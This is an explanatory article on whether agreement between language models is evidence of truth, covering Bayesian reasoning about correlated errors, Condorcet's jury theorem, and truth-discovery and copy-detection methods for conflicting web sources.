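# Does checking language models against each other find truth or entrench shared errors?

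## What a consistency check does and why agreement can be evidence

A cross-model consistency check compares the answers of two or more different language models to the same question, without a known correct answer to mark them against. Developers treat agreement as a sign of truth and disagreement as a warning. They use these checks on model output that people have no time to verify by hand, especially synthetic data, meaning training or test examples whose text or labels came from a model. The check costs little to run and is easy to automate. Its weakness is that models can also agree because they have learned the same mistake.

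Suppose a developer wants a few thousand history questions with answers to train a new model. One model writes an entry that gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A second model, which has not seen the entry, gets only the question and correctly answers 1941. A short program compares the two years and then keeps the entry, flags it for a person to review, or deletes it, depending on the rule the developer chose beforehand. If the second model had also answered 1942, the wrong entry would have gone into the dataset unflagged, because the program compares the answers only with each other and not with a historical source.

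Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this same question to introduce a variant that needs less computation because the second model doesn't generate an answer. Instead, the researchers measure how improbable each word of the first model's answer is under the second model's probabilities. In their example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answers 1942 with confidence, Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability, and the mismatch flags the answer as a possible error. The second model is used to catch confident errors, which the first model's own uncertainty can't reveal. Self-consistency, which is agreement among repeated samples from one model, has much the same limit, because a model with a firm misconception will tend to repeat it.

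### Flags, votes and filters

Agreement does three different jobs in practice, and a mistake costs something different in each.

A disagreement flag is a rule that sends an item to review, correction or deletion when models differ on it. The flag does not show which model is right. Its value depends on how many of the wrong items trigger it, and it misses cases of false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim.

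Voting goes further by using agreement to choose the answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write twelve candidate solutions to each problem and a panel of four models from different developers solve it once each. Liu used the panel's most common answer to choose which candidate to return. On the thirty problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, this method returned a correct solution 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for the most common answer among the original twelve. The difference is only six problems, but the panel found a correct candidate every time the pool contained one. On graduate-level science questions, the advantage shrank to 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from noise, and Liu found more cases there in which all four models gave the same wrong answer.

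A consistency check used as a filter keeps only the dataset entries that models agree on. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) used such a filter to select training questions for a system that searches the scientific literature. For each candidate question and answer, four models drawn at random from a pool of twenty each judged whether the answer was correct and whether it was the only correct one. The pair was discarded if any of the four rejected it. The models could also search for evidence, so they had more to rely on than what they learned in training, unlike in a bare comparison of answers. With or without search, this kind of filter removes entries the models disagree about, even when those entries are correct.

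### What agreement is worth

All of these uses rely on inferring that an answer is probably right because the models agree on it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the strength of that inference depends on how often the models agree on an answer when it is right, compared with how often they agree on it when it is wrong.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 two-option questions, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one model being wrong on a question doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong on it. Both models are then right on 640 questions, both are wrong on 40, and they disagree on the other 320. With only two options, two wrong models give the same answer, so the models agree on 680 questions and are right on 640 of them. Agreement with the second model therefore raises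 the chance that the first model's answer is right from 80% to 94.1%. When the two disagree, the first model's answer is right only half the time.

If each question instead has four wrong answers, all equally likely, the models are still both wrong on 40 questions, but they give the same wrong answer on only 10 of them. An agreed answer is then right in 640 cases out of 650, or 98.5%. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point about witnesses in 1946, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes at length. A lying witness could have told any of a great many stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for several of them to tell the same one. Similarly, two models can give different wrong answers when a question asks for a date or a surname, but not when it asks for a true-or-false label. The 98.5% figure depends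 on the wrong answers being equally likely, though, and for the American entry into the war, 1942 is a far more tempting mistake than 1957. If two models always make the same tempting mistake when they are both wrong, the figure drops back to 94.1%.

The reliability of agreement can drop further. If the two models share every error, they agree on all 1,000 questions and are right on 800. An agreed answer is then right 80% of the time, the same as the first model's answer alone, so the second model adds nothing. A user cannot tell from the outputs that this has happened. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether every member is right or every member is wrong.

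Lewis held that independent reports must also each have at least a little credibility of their own for their agreement to be evidence. A later proof in the same encyclopedia entry supports him. It shows that if neither of two independent reports raises the probability of a claim on its own, their agreement does not raise it. For example, two models that guess at random on two-option questions will agree half the time, and half of their shared answers will be wrong.

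The probability that an agreed claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, showed that the classical formula for agreeing votes leaves this out. A model that is right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike, is four times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so two independent acceptances multiply the odds that a claim is true by sixteen. Starting from even odds, that gives 16 to 1, the familiar 94.1%. But if only one in ten of the candidate claims is true, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and two acceptances bring them to 16 to 9, or 64%. The 94.1% figure still holds as an average over everything the models agree on, because their joint rejections are now right 99.3% of the time. But someone filtering claims for a dataset keeps only the acceptances, so the relevant figure is 64%.

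### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for asking more models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns majority votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the (odd-numbered) group and approaches certainty.

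If three voters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such voters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Three voters reach only 89.6%, compared with 94.1% for two agreeing models, because the lower figure averages over every question, including those on which the voters split, while the higher one covers only questions on which the models agreed. Condorcet also had a formula for the probability that a majority is right given its margin. If the majority leads by m votes, and both answers were equally plausible beforehand, that probability is pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ), where p is the accuracy of each voter. A vote of three to nil gives 98.5%, but a vote of two to one gives 80%, the same as a single model,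 because the two opposed votes cancel. A system that reports only the majority's answer therefore doesn't show which of these probabilities applies.

Even a good panel can split. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, produce a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two dissent about 61% of the time. Independent, fallible advisers will sometimes disagree, so a large panel that hardly ever splits on hard questions should make its user suspicious.

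*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: equal competence, better-than-chance accuracy, independence, exactly two alternatives, and a vote from everyone. Equal competence matters less than some of the others, because voters of somewhat unequal skill can still form a good majority. But if voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. For example, three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time yield a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

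The theorem requires voters to be independent given the truth. Two good models will often agree because both have found the correct answer, which is compatible with this assumption, but their errors must be unrelated. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that keeping voters apart does not guarantee this. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witness, and if the witness lies convincingly, they will tend to go wrong together. Similarly, language models that never see each other's outputs may have learned the same errors from the same web pages.

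A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose four questions in five are straightforward, and each model gets 95% of them right. The fifth is misleading, perhaps because of a popular myth, and each model gets only 20% of those right. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, and its errors are independent of the other models' errors within each type of question. On two-option questions, an answer that two models agree on is right 84.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% if all questions were equally hard. Adding more models helps only at first. A very large panel would be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy would return to about 80%.

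Real panels can gain much less from voting than they would if their members' errors were independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been about 94.3% accurate, but the actual vote was 87.7% accurate. The paper describes this as consistent with weak positive correlation. However, the vote gained only one percentage point over the best classifier, instead of nearly eight, which suggests that the correlation was not weak. This is hardly surprising, since all three classifiers ran on the same underlying model with different inputs.

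Using different models is the obvious way to reduce shared errors, but it helps less reliably than one might hope. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review thirty pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. The errors caught in separate sessions of the same model overlapped by 52.2%, and those caught by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. Different models therefore caught a somewhat more varied set of errors, but the reviewers also differed in ability and instructions, so it is hard to credit the change of model alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that unanimous verdicts from a panel of nine models from seven families were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the models had erred independently.

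### Agreeing, being wrong, and being wrong together

Much confusion about these checks comes from not distinguishing how often models agree, how often they are wrong, and how much their errors fall on the same questions. Error correlation, written ρ, measures only the last. Kohli computes it by marking each model right or wrong on every question and correlating the two records. A value of 0 means the records are unrelated, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. If two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, we would expect both to fail on 40 questions by chance, and on 200 if their errors overlapped completely. If both fail on 120, halfway between, ρ is 0.5.

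The following pairs are invented, and all the questions have two options.

| Pair | Each model right | Models agree | Both wrong | ρ | Agreed answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, errors unrelated | 95% | 90.5% | 0.25% | 0 | 99.7% |
| Less accurate, errors mostly shared | 80% | 90.5% | 15.25% | 0.70 | 83.1% |
| Inaccurate, errors unrelated | 60% | 52% | 16% | 0 | 69.2% |

The 95% pair and the 80% pair agree equally often, so someone who sees only their answers cannot tell them apart. Yet the 95% pair's agreement is nearly conclusive, while the 80% pair's is barely stronger evidence than a single model's answer. The 60% pair is wrong together slightly more often than the 80% pair, but its error correlation is zero because two models that fail so often would be wrong together at this rate by chance.

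Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models chose the same letter more often than chance would predict, so shared response tendencies can produce agreement without shared knowledge.

When a question has more than two options, two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. A consistency check then flags the disagreement, and the error may be caught. If both give the same wrong answer, the check doesn't flag it. *Agreement when both wrong* is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use "correlated errors" for this tendency to choose the same incorrect option, whereas Liu measures it separately from ρ,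 the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong records. The distinction matters for open-ended questions, where two models can have a high ρ and still disagree on most of the questions they both get wrong.

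## How truth discovery weighs conflicting web sources

The calculations in the previous section assumed that voters were equally accurate and that their accuracy was known. Web sources usually meet neither condition. *Towards Veracity Challenge in Big Data*, by Gao, Li and colleagues, gives the example of seven online bookshops' author listings for one book, *Rapid Contextual Design*. Barnes & Noble named all three authors, Powell's Books named only Karen Holtzblatt, and Mellon's Books named only Jessamyn Wendell. Taking the most common list would give careless and careful shops equal weight, but the listings alone don't show which shops are careful.

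Yin, Han and Yu (2007), in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web*, defined the Veracity problem as finding the true facts among conflicting claims without knowing in advance which websites to trust. Their solution relies on a circular definition, in which a site is trustworthy if it provides many true facts, and a fact is likely to be true if many trustworthy sites provide it. An algorithm can therefore start with a guess about how trustworthy the sites are, use it to rate the facts, use those ratings to correct the guess, and repeat. Methods of this kind, called truth discovery, estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, using only the conflicting claims. A panel of language models with no answer key presents the same problem, with models in place of websites.

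### TruthFinder step by step

Yin and colleagues' TruthFinder algorithm assumes that a question usually has one true answer, that the true answer looks the same or nearly the same on different sites, that false answers on different sites seldom match, and that a site that is right about most things will probably be right about others. It depends most heavily on the assumption that false answers seldom match, which is another form of the independence assumption in Condorcet's theorem.

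Suppose three bookshops list all three authors and two list only Holtzblatt. TruthFinder starts with the same trust in every shop. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set it at 0.8 when they rebuilt TruthFinder to test it, which gives each shop a 20% chance of being wrong. If the shops err independently, the three with the full list are all wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the two with the short list are both wrong with probability 0.2², or 4%. The initial confidence is 99.2% in the full list and 96% in the short one. These add up to far more than 100% because TruthFinder calculates each answer's confidence from the sites that support it and ignores the sites that contradict it.

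The algorithm uses logarithms to avoid multiplying very small numbers. An answer's score is the sum of −ln(1 − T) over the sites that give it, where T is a site's trust. The full list scores 4.83 and the short list 3.22.

TruthFinder next adds support from similar answers. A shop that names only one of the three authors provides some evidence for the full list, but a shop that names all three provides no evidence that Holtzblatt wrote the book alone. TruthFinder therefore adds part of the short list's score to the full list's, in proportion to their similarity and to a constant, ρ. If the similarity is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, the full list's score rises by 1.29 to 6.12.

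The algorithm then converts each score σ into a confidence between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−γσ)). With γ at 1, the full list gets 99.8% and the short list 96.2%. Yin and colleagues added γ, the damping factor, because sites that give similar answers are often not independent, in which case their agreement deserves less confidence than the multiplication gives it. With γ at 0.1, the value Waguih and Berti-Équille chose, the lists get 64.8% and 58.0%.

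Damping, though, applies the same γ to every answer, so TruthFinder gives a list the same confidence whether three shops took it from one supplier or each checked the book's cover. Damping also does not change the ranking of answers within a round, so the answer with the highest score still gets the highest confidence.

Finally, each site's trust becomes the average confidence of the answers it gives, and the calculation repeats with the new values. When trust has almost stopped changing, the algorithm returns the most confident answer to each question. This took two to five rounds on the five real datasets in Waguih and Berti-Équille's tests.

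Tiny differences in score can decide TruthFinder's result. The same researchers ran it on a toy example in which four sources gave the affiliations of four computer scientists, and one source was right about all four. The algorithm gave every source the same trust to four decimal places and found only one correct affiliation. In one case, the correct employer scored 0.50100 and a wrong one scored 0.50101.

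### The accuracy-weighted vote

A later method also counts the sources that contradict an answer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, assume that each question has one true value and n false ones, and that a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the false ones. A source with accuracy A then gives the true value with probability A and any particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. It is therefore nA/(1 − A) times as likely to claim a value if that value is true as if another value is true. For independent sources these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Each source adds ln(nA/(1 − A)) to the score of the value it claims, and the method chooses the value with the highest total.

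With ten possible false values, a source that is right 90% of the time adds ln 90, or 4.50, to the score of the value it reports, and a source that is right 60% of the time adds ln 15, or 2.71. Two 60% sources that agree add 5.42, which outweighs a 90% source that disagrees with them.

Under these assumptions, the odds favour the two weak sources over the strong one by 2.5 to 1. The weak sources are right only if both find the truth and the strong source gives one particular false value, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.36%. The strong source is right only if it finds the truth and both weak sources give the same particular false value, which has probability 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.144%.

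The result depends on n. On a true-or-false question, n is 1, so the strong source adds 2.20 and the weak ones only 0.41 each, and the strong source wins easily. The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose instead that one tempting mistake, such as the wrong year for the American entry into the war, accounts for half of the weak sources' errors. When the strong source is right, each weak source then gives that value 20% of the time instead of 4%. If both give it, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the strong source, but the formula would still choose the weak pair.

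In practice nobody knows A, so Dong and colleagues estimate it in a loop, as in TruthFinder. They start by giving every source the same accuracy. Then they calculate the probability of each value, set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values, and repeat these two steps. They tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books, checking a sample of 100 books against their covers. The most common list was right for 71% of the sampled books, and weighting the shops by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%.

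### Dawid and Skene's error rates

Statisticians worked on the same problem long before the web. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, in which the people recording a patient's condition make mistakes and the true condition may be unavailable. Their model uses only the recorded answers to estimate the true conditions and how often each person errs. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to a group of anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health.

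The model gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. Suppose an anaesthetist rates 95% of unfit patients as unfit, but also 40% of fit ones. If half the patients are fit, this rater is right 77.5% of the time. The accuracy-weighted vote would give both ratings the same weight, even though a rating of "unfit" multiplies the odds that the patient is unfit by only 2.4 (0.95 divided by 0.40), while a rating of "fit" multiplies the odds that the patient is fit by 12 (0.60 divided by 0.05).

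Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of the model, describes two alternating steps. One calculates the probability of each possible true label for each patient, based on the raters' responses, their error tables and how common each label is. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error tables, counting a patient who is 70% likely to be unfit as 0.7 of an unfit patient. Dawid and Skene call this procedure, the EM algorithm, a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that make the recorded ratings most probable. Those estimates can still be wrong about the patients if the model's assumptions fail.

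The crucial assumption is that the raters' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed. This is conditional independence, which Condorcet's theorem also requires of voters. Without it, the probabilities of the individual ratings can't simply be multiplied together. Difficult cases violate this assumption. In the earlier example, voters are right 80% of the time overall but usually wrong on misleading questions. Each voter would agree with a large panel's majority on 95% of the straightforward questions and 80% of the misleading ones, so a model that took the majority answers as true would estimate each voter's accuracy at 92%.

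Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extended Dawid and Skene's model to include each item's difficulty, so the model can attribute some errors to the question instead of the rater. This can correct an overconfident estimate of the raters, but it can't show that the majority is wrong on a hard question unless some raters have proved more reliable elsewhere. The same limitation applies when researchers fit these models to panels of language models.

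### How a wrong majority gains trust

All these methods estimate how reliable each source is from the answers the sources themselves supply. If most sources share an error, a method can wrongly rate them as reliable. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, illustrates this with five sources that give the affiliations of five computer scientists. Source A is right about all five. Sources D and E copied from source C, though E changed some answers, and all three are wrong about the same three people.

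The table applies the accuracy-weighted vote to their example without accounting for the copying. It assumes ten possible false values and a starting accuracy of 80% for every source.

| Source | Actually right | Agrees with the majority | Starting weight | Weight after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.69 | 0.98 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.69 | 6.86 |
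| D | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.69 | 6.86 |
| E | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.69 | 3.63 |

Source A, the only one without an error, loses almost half its weight, while two sources that are wrong more often than right nearly double theirs. For one of the researchers, David DeWitt, the wrong employer leads by 11.1 to 7.4 in the first vote and by 17.4 to 2.9 in the second, and further rounds widen the gap. The accuracy estimates then settle at 40% for A and almost 100% for C and D, so convergence does not show that the loop has found the truth.

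Better starting values don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose each source starts at its real accuracy, except for A, which starts at 97% because a source with 100% accuracy would have infinite weight. The first vote then gets all five researchers right. But if the method re-estimates the accuracies from its own answers, one error returns in the second vote and all three are back by the third. In this example, knowing the real accuracies helps only if the method keeps them fixed. Five questions are very few, however, and with a larger dataset the answers might stay correct.

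The loop can also favour a correct minority, which is the main reason to prefer it to a simple vote. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and one gives Hawaii. In the example, truth discovery selects Hawaii, supposedly because the source that gives it is more reliable.

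The claims in this example don't support that choice. One source is alone in giving Hawaii for Obama, but it agrees with a second source on Virginia for George Washington. A third source is alone in giving Maryland for Washington, but it agrees with the second on Obama. The first and third sources agree about three of the other politicians, and all three sources disagree about Mahatma Gandhi. A method that starts with equal trust and uses only the pattern of agreement has no basis for preferring the first source or the third. If it accepts Hawaii against two sources, it should also accept Maryland against two. Only something outside that pattern, such as a lucky tie-break on Gandhi's birthplace, can produce the survey's answer.

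Truth discovery can select a minority's correct answer when the people in that minority have been reliable on other questions. Gao and colleagues report error rates for crowd answers to quiz questions at ten levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, majority voting was wrong 3.0% of the time, and a method that weighted people by estimated reliability was wrong 1.3% of the time. At the hardest level, the error rates were 52.3% and 20.5%. This is probably because the majority is usually right on easy questions, so the method can identify people who know more by their agreement with the majority there, then give their answers more weight on questions that most people get wrong. This doesn't work if the people who do well on easy questions also share the popular mistakes on hard ones.

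### Tests on stock and flight websites

Real websites provide evidence of both outcomes. For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues collected data on 1,000 stocks in July 2011 and 1,200 flights in December 2011. They chose these subjects because errors cost people money or make them miss planes, so they expected the data to be fairly clean. They compared majority voting, which picks the most common value, with fifteen other methods. The figures below come from one day's data for each subject.

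| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 55 | 38 |
| Average number of different values per item | 3.7 | 1.45 |
| Items with only one value | 17% | 61% |
| Most common value correct | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| TruthFinder correct | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| Best method correct | 93.0% | 94.3% |

The flight sites disagreed much less than the stock sites, yet their most common value was wrong more often. Much of the conflict over stocks came from old data and from differences in definition, such as whether a dividend covered a quarter or a year. One stock site had not updated its figures for over a month. On flights, over half of the inconsistencies in the researchers' sample were plain errors, and some sites had copied wrong values from each other. A value that more than half the sites reported was right 98% of the time for stocks and 88% of the time for flights. For flights, this fell to 50% when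 only 50% to 60% of the sites agreed on the value.

The researchers had to decide what counted as correct without seeing the flights or trades themselves. For flights, they used the three airlines' own websites. For stocks, they took a vote among five popular financial sites, all of which were among the 55 being tested. The stock results therefore measure agreement with those five sites, and an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

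The best methods improved on majority voting by 2.2 percentage points for stocks and 7.9 for flights. The best method for stocks estimated a separate accuracy for each kind of information, such as price or trading volume. The best method for flights estimated which sites had copied from others and gave less weight to copied values, but it scored 89.2% on stocks, below majority voting. Even the best method for stocks did no better than the best single website, although a user would have needed to know which site that was.

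TruthFinder's result on flights shows the loop in the table above occurring in real data. Groups of sites that repeated the same errors looked accurate because their answers dominated, and sites with the right answers looked unreliable. Eleven of the fifteen methods did worse than majority voting on flights. When Li and colleagues supplied each site's accuracy, measured against the airlines' data, and ran the methods without the loop, all fifteen did better than voting, and TruthFinder rose from 79.3% to 95.7%. The methods therefore failed mainly because they estimated trust badly, and weighting sources by accuracy worked well when the accuracies came from outside the conflicting claims.

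Adding websites could also make the results worse. The researchers added sites in order of how many correct values each supplied. For most methods, performance peaked at five sites for stock data and nine for flight data, then fell.

### Twelve methods compared with a simple vote

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared twelve truth discovery algorithms on five real datasets and thousands of artificial ones. Berti-Équille had already worked in the field, helping to develop the accuracy-weighted vote. They concluded that none of the algorithms had a clear advantage over majority voting once they took running time into account.

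On the real datasets, the best algorithm for each one beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 percentage points. This is a high estimate, because the best algorithm was chosen after the results were known. Over half of the total gain came from the flight data, where an accuracy-weighted method scored 91.1% and voting scored about 82%. TruthFinder again did worse than voting on that dataset, scoring 79.7%. TruthFinder came first on the weather data, but by only 1.4 points, and the best gain on biographical facts was 0.2 points.

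One algorithm scored perfectly on the bookshop data, but its published error rates imply that the researchers' version of the test contained no false claims to reject. Majority voting scored 98% on that version, whereas Dong and colleagues reported 71% for majority voting on the same bookshops. The two groups prepared and scored the data differently, so the figures aren't comparable, but they do show how much the apparent benefit of truth discovery depends on how researchers set up a test.

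Waguih and Berti-Équille controlled how reliable the sources were in their artificial data. Each dataset in their main tests had 50 sources and 1,000 questions. When 80% of the sources were always right, nearly every method, including majority voting, scored close to 100%. When 80% were always wrong and each question had only a few answers, most methods scored between 10% and 40%, which was worse than random guessing. These tests were not designed to study copying, so the methods can fail without it if most sources are unreliable.

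Results in the pessimistic tests improved when sources gave a wider range of answers. Wrong sources then split their votes among many false values, so a minority of good sources could form the largest group that agreed. On a question with only two possible answers, all the wrong sources give the same answer, and the loop starts by rewarding them for agreeing.

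## How truth discovery handles sources that copy or share errors

Truth discovery goes wrong when sources repeat each other's mistakes, because it counts every repetition as further support. Discarding repeated answers would not solve the problem, since accurate sources also agree with each other. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong and colleagues look at which answers two sources share. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources will often both give the true one but will seldom make the same mistake. Shared false answers are therefore much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues compare this to the way teachers catch pupils who copy in a multiple-choice quiz, where studying could explain why two pupils have the same right answers but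 not why they have the same wrong ones.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely false answers. Suppose also that a site that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other site and finds the rest itself.

If the sites are independent, both give the true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If one copies, it repeats the other's answer 80% of the time, and that answer is true 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it works alone, and both are right with probability 64%. The total probability that both are right when one copies is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 76.8%. A shared true answer is 1.2 times as likely if one site copies, so seeing one multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2.

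If two independent sites are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong with probability 4%, and both give the same one of ten false answers with probability 0.4%. If one site instead copies 80% of its answers from the other, the probability of a shared false answer is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 16.1%, which is 40 times as high.

| What the two sites give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying multiplied by |
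|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40.2 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Dong and colleagues started from a 20% chance of copying in their tests. With that starting chance, two sites that agree on eight questions out of ten have about a 4% chance of copying if all eight shared answers are true, but a 99.9% chance if three are false. A simple count of agreements would treat both cases alike.

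More generally, suppose each site, working alone, gives a particular answer with probability s, and a copier copies a share c of its answers. If two sites both give that answer, the odds that one copied the other are multiplied by c/s + 1 − c. With c at 80%, this factor is 1.2 when s is 80% and 40.2 when s is 2%. The factor doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. A shared answer is stronger evidence of copying when it is rarer, and the method treats false answers as rare only because it assumes that errors are spread over many possibilities.

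In their survey, Li and colleagues point out that copy detection becomes ineffective when the original source is very good. If two sites are each right 97% of the time, a shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.02, and there are few shared errors to find. The copied answers are mostly right, though.

The method also has to work out which shared answers are false. It repeatedly estimates which sites copy, uses those estimates to choose the answers, and uses the chosen answers to estimate copying again. Dong and colleagues stress that it must account for copying from the first round onward. Otherwise, a much-copied site's errors can win the first vote and be treated as true, and sharing true answers is only weak evidence of copying.

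### Who copied whom, and what a copied vote is worth

The method infers the direction of copying by comparing the accuracy of the shared answers with the accuracy of each site. If one site is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and 90% of their shared answers are right, the weaker site probably copied from the stronger one. Under the same assumptions as before, ten shared answers with nine true favour that direction by about 5 to 1. If only six of the ten are true, the odds are about 32 to 1 that the stronger site copied from the weaker one and found better answers elsewhere. This comparison can't show the direction of copying when both sites are equally accurate.

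A copier can check or correct some of what it copies, so the method reduces its vote instead of removing it. The first site counted for an answer gets a full vote. Each later site also starts with a full vote, but for every site already counted, the method multiplies that vote by the probability that the later site did not copy this answer from the earlier one. If three sites give the same answer, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80% of their answers, the votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14.

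This changes the result for the five sources and five computer scientists in the previous section. Source A was right about everyone, while D and E had copied from C. Dong and colleagues note that A and B also share three of their five answers, so simply comparing answers doesn't show who copied. In the first round, the method gives A and B an 87% chance of being dependent, compared with 99% for each pair among C, D and E. For one researcher, Halevy, the two votes for the correct employer count as 1.30 and the three votes for the wrong one count as 1.24.

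Once the method accepts the correct employer by that narrow margin, it treats the answers that A and B share as true, and the probability that they are dependent falls to 18%. Their combined vote for Halevy's employer rises to 1.85, while the opposing vote stays at about 1.25. The method identifies the correct employer for four of the five researchers. It misses Carey's because A and B name different employers and have one vote each.

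When the method also weights sources by their estimated accuracy, it corrects its answer for Carey's employer in the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates are 97% for A, 61% for B, 40% for C and D, and 21% for E, all close to the real figures. Without copy detection, the same answers led to estimates of 40% for A and almost 100% for C and D. But the recovery began with a lead of 0.06 votes, and it needed a second source that agreed with A and had not copied from C.

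In a test of identifying who wrote 100 books, majority voting was right 71% of the time, accuracy weighting 79%, and copy detection alone 83%. Combining copy detection with accuracy weighting reached 87%, and giving credit for similar author lists raised this to 89%. Copying was common, with the method rating 508 of the 2,916 pairs of bookshops that listed at least ten of the same books as probably dependent. The shops that others copied most were not especially good sources, and a majority vote among the ten most copied was right for only 58% of the books.

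Dong and colleagues also simulated attacks in which a group of sites, competing with 25 others, all gave the same false answer to one question. One attacker answered the remaining questions on its own, getting half of them wrong, and the others copied from it. When they copied everything, 1,000 attackers could not overturn the true answer. When they copied 80% of the time and otherwise answered at random, about 500 could. When they copied only half the time, six were enough, because they looked like independent sources. Copy detection therefore works best against wholesale duplication and can miss sources that share some errors but differ on much else.

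### What changes when the sources are language models

Dong and colleagues tested their method on websites and simulated data, so we can only infer from its assumptions how it would perform on a panel of language models. It assumes that a source's answers to different questions are independent, that copying between one pair of sources is unrelated to copying between any other pair, and that copying within a pair goes in only one direction. The basic version also assumes that each question has one true answer and that errors are spread evenly across the false ones. When they broke several of these assumptions in simulations, accuracy did not change with at least 50 sources and changed by at most two percentage points with 25.

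Language models mostly do not copy each other's answers, but they learn from much of the same text. The method may still work in that case, because its definition of dependence includes two sources that draw on a hidden third, and some of the simulations removed the accurate original sites and kept their copies. The bigger problem is that nearly all models may depend on the same text. In the example above, the method could correct C, D and E because A and B were outside their group. If every pair of models had a 99% chance of being dependent, five models that agreed would still outvote two that disagreed with them, by 1.26 votes to 1.21.

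Popular misconceptions cause a different problem by making shared errors weaker evidence of copying. If each source is right 80% of the time and half of its errors fall on one tempting answer, it gives that answer 10% of the time. Sharing that answer then multiplies the odds of copying by 8 instead of 40. If each model repeats a misconception 80% of the time, the multiplier is 1.2, the same as for a true answer in the table above.

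The method can then penalise the models that are right. Suppose eight models out of ten repeat a misconception and two give the correct answer. If the method accepts the majority's answer, it treats the correct answer as a rare false one and raises the odds that the two models are copying each other by a factor of 40. It would then give their agreement less weight on later questions. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for cases where some false answers are more common than others, but it needs the distribution of false answers as an input. For language models, that means knowing how likely each kind of mistake is.

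Related questions can instead make the method overestimate the odds of copying. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may also give the wrong year for the treaty that followed and the wrong age for the general. If two models make all three mistakes, the method treats them as separate coincidences and multiplies the odds of copying by about 65,000, although one bad web page could explain all three.

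### Errors that sources share without copying

*Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) drops the assumption that sources resemble each other because of copying. It studies programs that extract facts from web pages. Two such programs can make the same mistake because they use similar rules, even if neither has access to the other's output. This resembles the situation of language models with similar training more closely than copying does.

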